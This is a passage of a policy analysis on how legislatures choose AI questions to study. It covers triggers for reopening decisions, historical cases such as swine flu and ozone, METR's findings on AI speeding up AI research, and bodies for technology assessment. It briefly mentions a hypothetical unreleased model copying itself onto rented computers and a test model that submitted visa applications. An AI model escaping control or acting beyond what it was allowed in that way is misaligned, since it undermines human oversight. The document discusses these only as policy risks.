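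The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. According to Casper and colleagues, the 2024 article also called for incident reporting and for monitoring AI in use, though it did not specify what regulators should do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* does not call for costly bans based on weak evidence. The two sides disagree mainly about how much governments should require now and how far to trust people who ask for more evidence. Casper and colleagues note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation, and that five of the 2024 article's authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Such ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

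US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and these comments offer a partial test of the worry about industry. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. So companies do not seem to be overwhelming regulators with citations in public comments. Casper and colleagues' complaint may still hold, because the study cannot show what companies keep to themselves or how their money influences research.

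*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a position between the two. It favours evidence-based policy, but counts modelling, simulated attacks and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harm. By that standard, the committee could take a warning about AI agents seriously before an agent had caused a disaster, provided somebody had tested the reasoning behind the warning.

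On loss of control, the committee might recommend compulsory incident reports now but ask for much stronger evidence before supporting a ban on certain agents, because a ban would cost more and be harder to reverse. In the earlier example, if the danger is 10% likely, a reporting rule that worked as well as the fallible study would be worth 25 units, which would easily justify a cost of 5.

Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the cost of process rules. They call the burden of registering a model practically negligible, and point out that the largest developers have already promised much of what the costlier measures would require. But complying with all 15 measures could still be a serious burden for a small company. Reports also have no value as evidence if officials lack the time or skill to read them, so a committee that recommends a reporting rule should say who will analyse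 the reports and who will pay for it.

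## Deciding in advance what would reopen a decision

Suppose the committee chooses loss of control, job displacement and software weaknesses for its three inquiries and postpones the other five questions. Some of its reasons will probably stop being true before the inquiries end, because the evidence is weak and AI changes quickly. By then, members will have defended the choice in public and staff will be busy. The committee can make it easier to change course by writing down, at the time of the decision, what would lead it to reconsider.

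A trigger is an observable sign, named in advance, that obliges a committee to reopen a decision. The committee needs triggers as well as scheduled reviews, held perhaps every six months. Triggers can catch changes between reviews, but only changes that somebody anticipated. Scheduled reviews give members a chance to notice the others.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger for reopening a decision needs an observable indicator, a threshold, someone to measure the indicator, someone who must respond, and a response prepared in advance. A promise to "look at biological weapons again if the danger grows" has none of these. If nobody is measuring the danger, a lack of bad news doesn't show that it has stayed the same, and each office can assume that another will respond unless one of them is required to.

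Governments often leave planning their response until last. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. A government should already know who would detect this, which agency would take charge and what legal power would let it shut the computers down. AI companies have made voluntary "if-then commitments" to adopt a safety measure if a model develops a dangerous capability. But companies set different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

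The right threshold depends on how long the response takes. If an indicator doubles every *d* months, the response takes *L* months, and the committee wants to act before the indicator reaches a harmful level *H*, then:

threshold = *H* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

In the earlier job displacement example, help arrived 27 months after the losses began: nine months to get the statistics, six to hold an inquiry and twelve to pass a law. If losses doubled every nine months, they would double three times in that period, so the committee would have to set its threshold at an eighth of the harmful level. If the committee had already held the inquiry and the legislature had passed a standby law, only the nine-month delay in the statistics would remain, and the threshold could be half the harmful level.

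Ordinary ups and downs in employment are much more likely to cross the lower threshold. Preparing a response therefore lets the committee wait for stronger evidence and respond to fewer false alarms.

### Swine flu in 1976

The American swine flu programme, one of the four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner counted, had no triggers for reopening the decision. In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and hardly anyone under 50 had immunity.

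On 10 March, David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), met the agency's vaccine advisers. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg later interviewed many of those involved for a study commissioned by the health secretary. *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of that 1978 study, reports that most advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20% but did not debate these figures at the meeting. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. A reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered.

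Sencer then wrote a memorandum that called the situation "go or no go". Manufacturers needed a decision within two weeks to secure enough eggs for growing the vaccine. That deadline applied only to manufacture, but Sencer combined manufacture, planning, vaccination and monitoring into one decision. The plan was to vaccinate 213 million people in three months, at an estimated cost of $134 million. President Gerald Ford announced the programme that month.

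Vaccination did not begin until 1 October because manufacturers first insisted on legal protection against injury claims. According to *Starting and Stopping*, another chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's study, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. Over the same period, doctors found one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

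In late November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. When a state official telephoned the CDC, the doctor who took the call showed no interest in an isolated case. More cases followed in Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. The CDC surveyed neurologists in 11 states and found signs of higher risk among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December.

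A later study, *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program*, found 1,098 cases of the syndrome between October and January, 532 of them in people who had recently received the vaccine. Some of the vaccinated people would have fallen ill anyway. The study estimated the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases among 40 million people.

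The side effect ended the programme, but the absence of an epidemic should have prompted a review much earlier. Nobody had decided how many months without a second outbreak would count as evidence against a pandemic. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have ordered the vaccine in March but started mass vaccination only after a second outbreak of a stated size. Leading sceptics in the states told them that their states could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months if the virus had returned.

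Sencer's staff had a serious objection to waiting. Vaccinated people take two weeks to develop immunity, while influenza makes people ill within days and air travellers can carry it across the country. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Donald Millar, who had run the programme at the CDC, still maintained that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake.

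A rough calculation gives their view some support. The 1957 influenza pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans, by the usual estimate of the time. A 2% chance of a similar pandemic means 1,400 expected deaths. If vaccination prevented a third of them, it would save about 470 lives, compared with some 400 cases of a paralysis from which most patients recover. Given the advisers' own odds, vaccinating before a second outbreak was defensible in March. The case for it weakened with each month that passed without an outbreak, but the plan did not require anyone to repeat the calculation.

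Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to start vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves "serious question and debate". They also think the programme was harder to stop because it had become a presidential initiative.

In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended setting points for formal review whenever a decision rests on very limited scientific data. Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the programme in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg thought more formal reviews would not have been enough, because officials had never listed the assumptions behind the original decision. Two of those assumptions, that one dose per person would be enough and that manufacturers would need no new liability law, had proved false by the end of the summer.

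The AI committee could publish its assumptions alongside the questions it chose. For example, it may have postponed the question of biological weapons because it assumed that the security services were already studying them. At each review, staff could check every assumption and report which ones no longer hold.

### How governments kept revising the ozone agreements

Governments responded to the threat to the ozone layer in stages. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs.

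The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them. These first steps were cheap because manufacturers could use other propellants or pumps. Governments mostly did not restrict CFCs in refrigerators.

The evidence then seemed to weaken. Between 1979 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, stopped looking for substitutes. Governments kept negotiating, and in March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs but committed countries to do research, share data and meet regularly.

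Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. A NASA satellite had recorded similar losses, but software had flagged the readings as possible errors. Computer models had not predicted this loss, so a trigger based on them would probably have missed it.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so the negotiators required governments to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, after expert panels had reported. Governments could then tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote if they could not reach consensus, and the change would bind every member without a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000,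 and in 1992 industrial countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Scientists now expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

Much of this success may be due to favourable conditions rather than scheduled reviews. Few companies made CFCs, with DuPont alone accounting for about a quarter of world production, and they could profit from selling substitutes. Officials could also measure the problem in tonnes.

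A few companies build the most capable AI models, just as a few companies produced CFCs. But anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it for download, and no substitute offers the benefits of a highly capable AI agent without some of its risks. Governments also have no single unit, like the tonne for CFCs, that would cover both job losses and biological weapons. A committee can still borrow the Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews and its simple procedure for changing limits, though four years between reviews would be far too long for AI.

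### Which AI policies depend on timing

Governments can begin some AI policies immediately, whatever they believe about the speed of progress. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, put technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and the monitoring of trends in this group. Other policies make sense only if AI develops at a particular speed. Strict safety requirements in the near future assume rapid progress, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes slow progress. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state these assumptions and match each policy to the evidence that should prompt it:

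| Policy | What should prompt action |
|---|---|
| Expertise, testing and monitoring | Nothing further, since these are useful at any speed |
| Support for research and skills | Nothing further, since stopping and restarting wastes money |
| Security and safety rules | A demonstrated capability, even in an unreleased model |
| Help for displaced workers | Measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity |

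The table simplifies the case of help for workers. Sarma and colleagues warn that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so a government has to build them before the statistics show a need. It can then decide from the statistics when to use them and how much to spend.

The review gives two examples of triggers. Governments should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

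A later chapter of the same review warns against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a particular policy. Capability thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their meaning at the time, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. This is a good argument against an automatic ban but a much weaker one against an automatic review, which takes a few weeks of staff time and leaves the committee free to change nothing.

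### How close AI is to RAND's two triggers

Several weeks of full-time work means at least 80 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR measured a task length of 12 hours for the best model of February 2026, double the figure for the previous leader, which was released two months earlier. Fewer than three more doublings would bring the measure to 80 hours.

Newer models may already have reached that level on well-specified projects, but METR's original set of tasks cannot show this because its results become unreliable above 16 hours. RAND's wording does not specify how often the AI must succeed, how much help it may have, or whether the project can come with a complete description of what to build. A committee that adopted this trigger would need to settle all three.

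The best public evidence on the automation of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that over 11 weeks METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025.

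The main published measurement, a single score combining many tests, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

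This evidence concerns the speed of progress, while RAND's trigger concerns the share of research that AI has automated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, provides part of the link. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

- **From models to methods:** models improve through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
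- **From methods to labour:** researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. If both matter equally and computing power is fixed, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast.
- **Harder discoveries:** as researchers use up the easier ideas, they need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI makes them about ten times as fast.

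Another simple model converts this speed into the share of work that AI does. If AI instantly does a share *f* of the work that used to fill researchers' time, and people do the rest at their old speed, research labour becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles its speed, a fourfold increase implies that AI does 75% of the work, and a tenfold increase implies 90%. On these assumptions, Anthropic has already passed RAND's threshold of one half.

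The assumptions could easily be wrong. AI might speed up people's work on every task without taking over any, which RAND would not count as automation. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase, close to Cotra's estimate, but people judge their own productivity poorly. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May partly for this reason.

People also still seem to direct the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation in which Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's research only by mid-2027. So AI has probably passed the halfway mark at Anthropic if the trigger counts work done, but not if it counts decisions about what to study.

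The committee has enough evidence for a review, but not for a strict new law. It might examine unreleased models earlier in its inquiry into loss of control, and ask the government to prepare help for displaced workers before the statistics show a need.

### Triggers for two postponed questions

The committee postponed its questions about biological weapons and AI companions and could draft a trigger for reopening each. The numbers below are illustrations, and the committee should ask specialists to set the actual ones.

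| Part | Biological weapons | AI companions and children |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | How much AI helps untrained people with harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon | Share of children aged 11 to 17 who talk to an AI companion every day and say they have tried to cut down and failed |
| Threshold | People using AI succeed at least twice as often as people using only the internet | 5% in a national survey |
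| Who measures | The government's AI testing institute, every three months | The statistics office, every six months |
| Who must respond | The committee's chair, who must call a meeting within 14 days | The committee's chair, who must call a hearing within 60 days |
| Prepared response | A private session with the security services, and draft rules requiring firms that sell DNA to check their customers | A list of records to demand from companies, and a draft duty to share data with researchers |

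Each trigger needs a backup in case the main indicator misses the danger. The committee could also meet if a developer releases a downloadable model as capable in biology as a model whose maker had restricted it. For AI companions, it could ask coroners and child protection services to report every serious case in which a chatbot may have played a part. A case might be a coincidence, like the deaths of three elderly people in Pittsburgh in October 1976 soon after their swine flu vaccinations. The committee should therefore ask the statistics office in advance how many cases to expect by chance.

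Before adopting a trigger, staff could apply it to the previous two years. If it would have gone off every month, the threshold is too low. If it would have missed an event that members now consider serious, they need a different indicator.

### How triggers fail

AI models can become too capable for a trigger's test to measure reliably. According to Understanding AI, the task length on METR's measure rose from about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT to 12 hours in February 2026. A committee that had chosen a 20-hour threshold that month would soon have depended on results METR considered unreliable. The committee can guard against this by requiring whoever runs a test to report when the best models approach its upper limit, and by treating that report as another trigger.

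The party that measures an indicator may also have an interest in the result. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the speed of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version, which the evaluator METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one private indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

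To its credit, Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access. However, it removed from the published assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but without the evidence the public cannot check the assessment's conclusion. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and a company in that position could gain from exaggerating its progress, so its bias may not always be towards reassurance. A legislature with the power to demand documents could have its own technical staff read the full version in private.

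AI systems can also cross a threshold without anyone acting. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to challenge them for years, yet none of these achievements alone changed policy dramatically. Arguments about whether a model has crossed a threshold can use up the time to respond. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, while Cotra argued from METR's findings that it already had. On 10 November, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

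The committee could avoid a similar argument by naming one official, such as the head of the legislature's research service, to rule on whether a threshold has been passed. It could also agree that if the official rules that it has, an inquiry into the postponed question will open 60 days later unless members vote in public to stop it.

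## Which body should choose the questions

The committee now scores evidence, checks its assumptions every six months and watches for triggers. That is a lot of work for a staff that can run only three inquiries, and much of it would probably stop after an election, when members leave and a new chair arrives. Another body could do some of it. The choice of body also affects which questions get asked, because each one hears from different people and answers to a different authority.

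### Five possible homes

The ratings below are judgements about typical bodies of each kind.

| Body | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Link to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee and its staff | Can start within weeks | A few generalists | Depends on the majority party | Direct, since members can draft a law |
| Standing technology assessment office | Weeks for a briefing, often over a year for a full study | Permanent specialists and outside panels | Fairly high if all parties oversee it | Good when a committee asked for the study |
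| Government science office | Months | Broad, with access to departments | Limited, since it serves ministers | Strong with ministers, weak with legislators |
| AI safety institute | Days or weeks for a test | Excellent on AI models, thin on jobs or discrimination | Limited, since it belongs to a ministry and needs companies' cooperation | Advises the ministry |
| Temporary commission | Usually a year or two | Recruited for the subject | High once appointed, though someone else sets its terms | Weak after it reports |

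Committees are weakest on expertise. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that they often relied on testimony from "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a programme. A committee that depends on AI companies' staff to explain AI agents is in a similar position.

AI safety institutes can test models that outsiders never see, but governments can change what the institutes study. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious security risks and crime rather than bias or free speech. In the United States, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to a White House office. An institute subject to this kind of political influence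 can still provide good evidence on loss of control, but it is poorly placed to judge whether that risk matters more than discrimination.

Temporary commissions can settle a dispute, as Warnock's did, but once they disband, nobody is left to revise the list of questions. The German parliament set up a commission on AI in 2018, with 19 of its own members and 19 outside experts. It reported in autumn 2020 and disbanded two years before ChatGPT appeared. One unusual strength of Germany's rules is that a quarter of the members of parliament can force it to set up such a commission even if the governing parties object.

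### An office for Congress

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Concern about pollution inspired the original idea, but *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) argues that members mainly wanted technical advice from outside the president's agencies. Industry leaders feared regulation in disguise, and critics called the idea "technology arrestment". Representative Emilio Daddario, its chief advocate, replied that the office would only supply information. Other members worried about losing their own authority, and one objected to describing the office's board as "policymaking". The bill's supporters promised that the office would not take over any of Congress's functions.

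The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* lists three sources of requests for studies: the chair of a congressional committee, the office's board, and the office's director after consulting the board. Individual members could not order a study, but a chair could pass on a request from the committee's senior minority member or from a majority of the committee.

The board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, so neither party had a majority if everyone voted. The director was a non-voting member. For a full assessment, staff wrote a proposal covering the scope, cost and timetable, and the board decided whether to approve it. The board also authorised the release of finished reports, but did not endorse their findings.

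The office produced about 750 publications in just over two decades, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. Congress capped its staff at 143 from 1985, and the office relied heavily on contractors and outside advisers. Its reports compared policy options without recommending one.

One of its best-known studies concerned lie detectors. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraph tests more on government employees, partly to find people who leaked secrets. Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, asked the office whether the tests worked. It found some evidence that they could help investigate particular crimes, but very little that they could screen employees in general.

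Screening has the same weakness as a fallible study of an unlikely danger, because few of the people tested are lying. If ten of 1,000 job applicants are lying and a test is right about 90% of people, it will flag about nine liars and 99 honest applicants.

Five years later, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 banned most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. Supporters cited the study, though trade unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the ban and many states already had restrictions. The law exempted government employers, even though Brooks had asked about government employees. The study was therefore most useful in a debate about private employers, which had not been Brooks's main concern.

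### Complaints and closure

The most common complaint was that the office was slow. Full reports could take 18 months or more, and some arrived after Congress had already decided. Its supporters pointed out that staff also gave briefings, testimony and informal advice while a study was under way. This partly answers the complaint, but a legislator who wanted a published report to cite still had to wait.

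Critics also complained about cost. In 1979, when senators raised claims of overspending on contracts, the office replied that most overruns came from changes in the scope of work. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995, which was small by federal standards but easy to identify and cut.

The argument that the office duplicated the work of others was weaker. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort to close the office, said other congressional agencies and the National Academies could do the same work. Jon Peha, an engineering professor, answered that the National Academies usually seek a consensus on what Congress should do, whereas many members want a trustworthy account of their options. Packard acknowledged that the office had done a good job.

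The accusation of bias did more lasting damage. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's independence and quality controls but attacked its study of President Reagan's planned missile defence system. The office's director chose three reviewers, who defended the study, but Heritage called them unsympathetic to missile defence. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, later said the office had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

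Even if every study was fair, the choice of studies could have favoured one party. Democrats chaired every House committee until 1995, and Republicans chaired Senate committees only from 1981 to 1987. The board, which had equal numbers from each party, could reject a request, but most requests had to come through a committee chair. Republicans who doubted the office's neutrality could reasonably ask which studies nobody had requested.

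Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and ended the office's funding the next year. Representative Henry Hyde, also a Republican, supported a plan to move the office's work to the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and about a third less money, but the plan failed. Congress never repealed the law that created the office. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget included no money for it.

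### Choosing topics and studying them

Daddario had hoped the Office of Technology Assessment would give early warnings about technology. According to Kunkle, Congress controlled the office so tightly that it mostly answered committees' requests instead. A committee usually requests a study once a subject already matters to it, so the office was better placed to examine known disputes than to raise neglected questions.

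One director, Russell Peterson, tried to change this in 1978. He invited suggestions from thousands of people inside and outside government and used them to draw up a list of about 30 priorities. Some members of Congress thought the office should follow their committees' needs instead. Peterson left in 1979, and the next director, John Gibbons, concentrated on serving committees. The office gained support in Congress but gave up much of its freedom to choose what to study.

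The Office of Technology Assessment's reputation for careful research is little evidence that it chose the right subjects. To test that, someone would have to list the requests it rejected and the dangers nobody proposed, then check which of them later proved serious. Its polygraph study succeeded partly because Representative Jack Brooks asked a narrow question that researchers could answer. Committees that want early warnings need to reserve some money for questions no chair has asked.

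### The partial replacement

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had reviewed the swine flu programme as the General Accounting Office, took over part of the work. In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 for a trial assessment but did not name a subject. Three senators asked about border control, a pressing concern after the attacks of 11 September, and GAO studied the use of fingerprints, facial recognition and similar methods. The subject again came from members who already had one in mind.

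GAO completed only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. In 2019 it created a science and technology team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. The team passed 100 within a few years. GAO has since published a framework for auditing government AI systems, several studies of AI in medicine, and two assessments of generative AI, in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 assessment examined generative AI's environmental effects and risks such as bias, poor security and loss of privacy.

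GAO puts studies required by law first, requests from congressional and committee leaders second, and requests from other members third. It can also start work on its own authority. This system gives Congress a reliable source of studies, but GAO has no equally divided board of legislators to compare all proposed technology topics and explain its priorities. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2020 that Congress had directed this work through reports attached to budget bills, without giving GAO specific legal authority for technology assessment.

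### How the German parliament selects topics

Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, has operated since 1990. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs it under a renewable contract, so its researchers do not work for a minister or a party.

Any parliamentary group or committee can propose a study. The office comments on what is already known and on its own ability to answer the question. A panel with one member from each parliamentary group then discusses the proposals and tries to reach agreement, and the research committee makes the formal decision. The committee also decides whether to accept the finished report for publication as a parliamentary paper. Ideas also come from the office, which looks for emerging subjects.

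The main difference from the American system is that an opposition group can make a proposal without going through a committee chair. This makes it harder for the majority to keep a subject off the list, although the majority can still refuse to approve the study. When parties look for agreement, they may drop questions that would embarrass one of them. They might drop a question about the concentration of power in a few firms, for example, if one party had close ties to those firms.

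The German office can also work quickly. It published a background paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after the chatbot's release, though full studies took longer. The committee could likewise ask for a short paper on all eight questions before it commits staff to any of them.

The office has survived several changes of government, perhaps partly because every group has a seat on the panel. The Danish Board of Technology lost its public funding despite its influence abroad. Neither outcome is strong evidence of whether an office picked the right topics.

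### Who supplies the questions

A fair procedure can still produce a lopsided list if only well-funded groups, such as companies, send in proposals. In June 2023 *Time* magazine published a document that OpenAI had sent to European officials the previous year, while they were drafting the AI Act. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves, and the final law did not automatically treat them as such. OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its views. That may be true, and the company had useful knowledge, but its argument would also have moved attention from the developers of AI models to the businesses that use them.

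Companies can also gain from drawing attention to danger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported exemptions for small firms, including in a California safety law that placed its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That is a good reply to the charge about smaller competitors, but Anthropic may still benefit when legislators study the risks it already spends money on.

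Philanthropists can shape the agenda by paying for advisers. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said this network drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also pointed to the funder's links with leading AI companies. Horizon replied it did not select fellows for their beliefs or direct their work. Even so, fellows' training and contacts could affect which dangers they think of first. Congress had few technical staff of its own, so refusing the help would have left it more dependent on companies.

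Campaign groups also supply questions. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The disclosures would help answer a question that independent forecasters cannot settle without company data. The group also has a position to promote. Its president, Brad Carson, helped found Public First, a political organisation that supports AI safeguards and received $20 million from Anthropic. An opposing group, Leading the Future, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It argues that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China.

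An interested party may still raise a good question, so the committee should publish who proposed each question, who funds them, and what they would gain if the question reached the agenda. The committee should also look for harms with no wealthy advocate. People who have lost benefits because of an automated decision, for example, seldom have a lobbyist, which is one reason to show the list of questions to a citizens' panel before the committee votes.

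### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a different kind of body, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. His administration had just announced an executive order and a voluntary accord with AI executives. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

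Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

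The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones); and "model control and accountability".

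Michael will also build a system for AI companies to report security breaches and other problems early. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force's first case, an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

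The task force is fast and close to decision-makers, but it has little independence. All the members named so far are federal officials. Before the task force first met, Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that one of its aims was to prevent "overregulation". A body with that aim might still recommend a rule, but it has less reason to look for evidence that one is needed.

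Its three subjects closely match the committee's questions about software weaknesses, biological weapons and loss of control. The three subjects do not include job displacement, children's use of AI companions, discrimination, concentration of power or election interference. Some of these issues may still come up, because the president promised to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. That list did not include trade unions, which would have much to contribute on jobs.

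An American committee with three inquiries could leave biological weapons to the force and study a subject the science advisers are not covering. Or it could examine biological weapons itself to check the force's work, especially if the findings stay secret. Leaving the subject to the force makes sense only if the committee can see enough of the findings to judge them.

### Dividing the work

Elected members should make the final choice and be accountable for it, but they don't have to draw up the list or study the questions. A permanent office could collect proposals from any party or member of the public, write two pages on each, and keep checking the questions that the committee postponed. A small legislature could hire a university to do this, as Germany does. Safety institutes could test AI models for the office without deciding which harms matter most.

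The committee could also let its opposition members choose one of the three inquiries. They might use that choice to embarrass the government, and requiring them to choose from the office's published list would only partly prevent this. But their choice could put a question the majority dislikes on the agenda, which an equally divided board cannot do if half its members vote no.

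## How AI questions reached legislatures from 2016 to 2026

Governments have been choosing which AI questions to address for at least ten years, mostly without a permanent office to list, rank and recheck them. Four episodes offer a rough test of the steps described so far: a White House report, the EU's AI Act, two California bills and the discovery of weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

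### The White House report of 2016

In May 2016 the Obama administration set up a subcommittee on AI with officials from 20 departments and agencies. The White House also held five public workshops and received 161 written responses to a request for information. This work led to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), which covered self-driving cars, drones, jobs, fairness, safety, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. It had no section on biological weapons, AI companions, false information in elections or the power of a few firms.

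The report defined general AI as a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. It concluded that long-term concerns about such systems "should have little impact on current policy", because industry experts agreed that general AI was at least decades away and because the government should take almost exactly the same steps in the near and medium term whether or not the concerns were justified. Those steps were to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund some research on longer-term risks.

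The second reason is stronger, because officials need not settle a disagreement that would not change their policy. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned about superintelligent AI for years, called the result "very promising" in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). But the two policies differed more than the officials thought. A government that expected general AI within 25 years would have had good reason to learn how to test advanced models itself. Britain and the United States did not announce institutes to do this until November 2023.

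The officials were also harder on alarming forecasts than on reassuring ones. Their covering letter called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036, yet the report cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance of it by 2040. To explain its caution, the report cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, when it actually took 40 years. But it also mentioned that experts had underestimated progress in image recognition, where the best systems' error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015.

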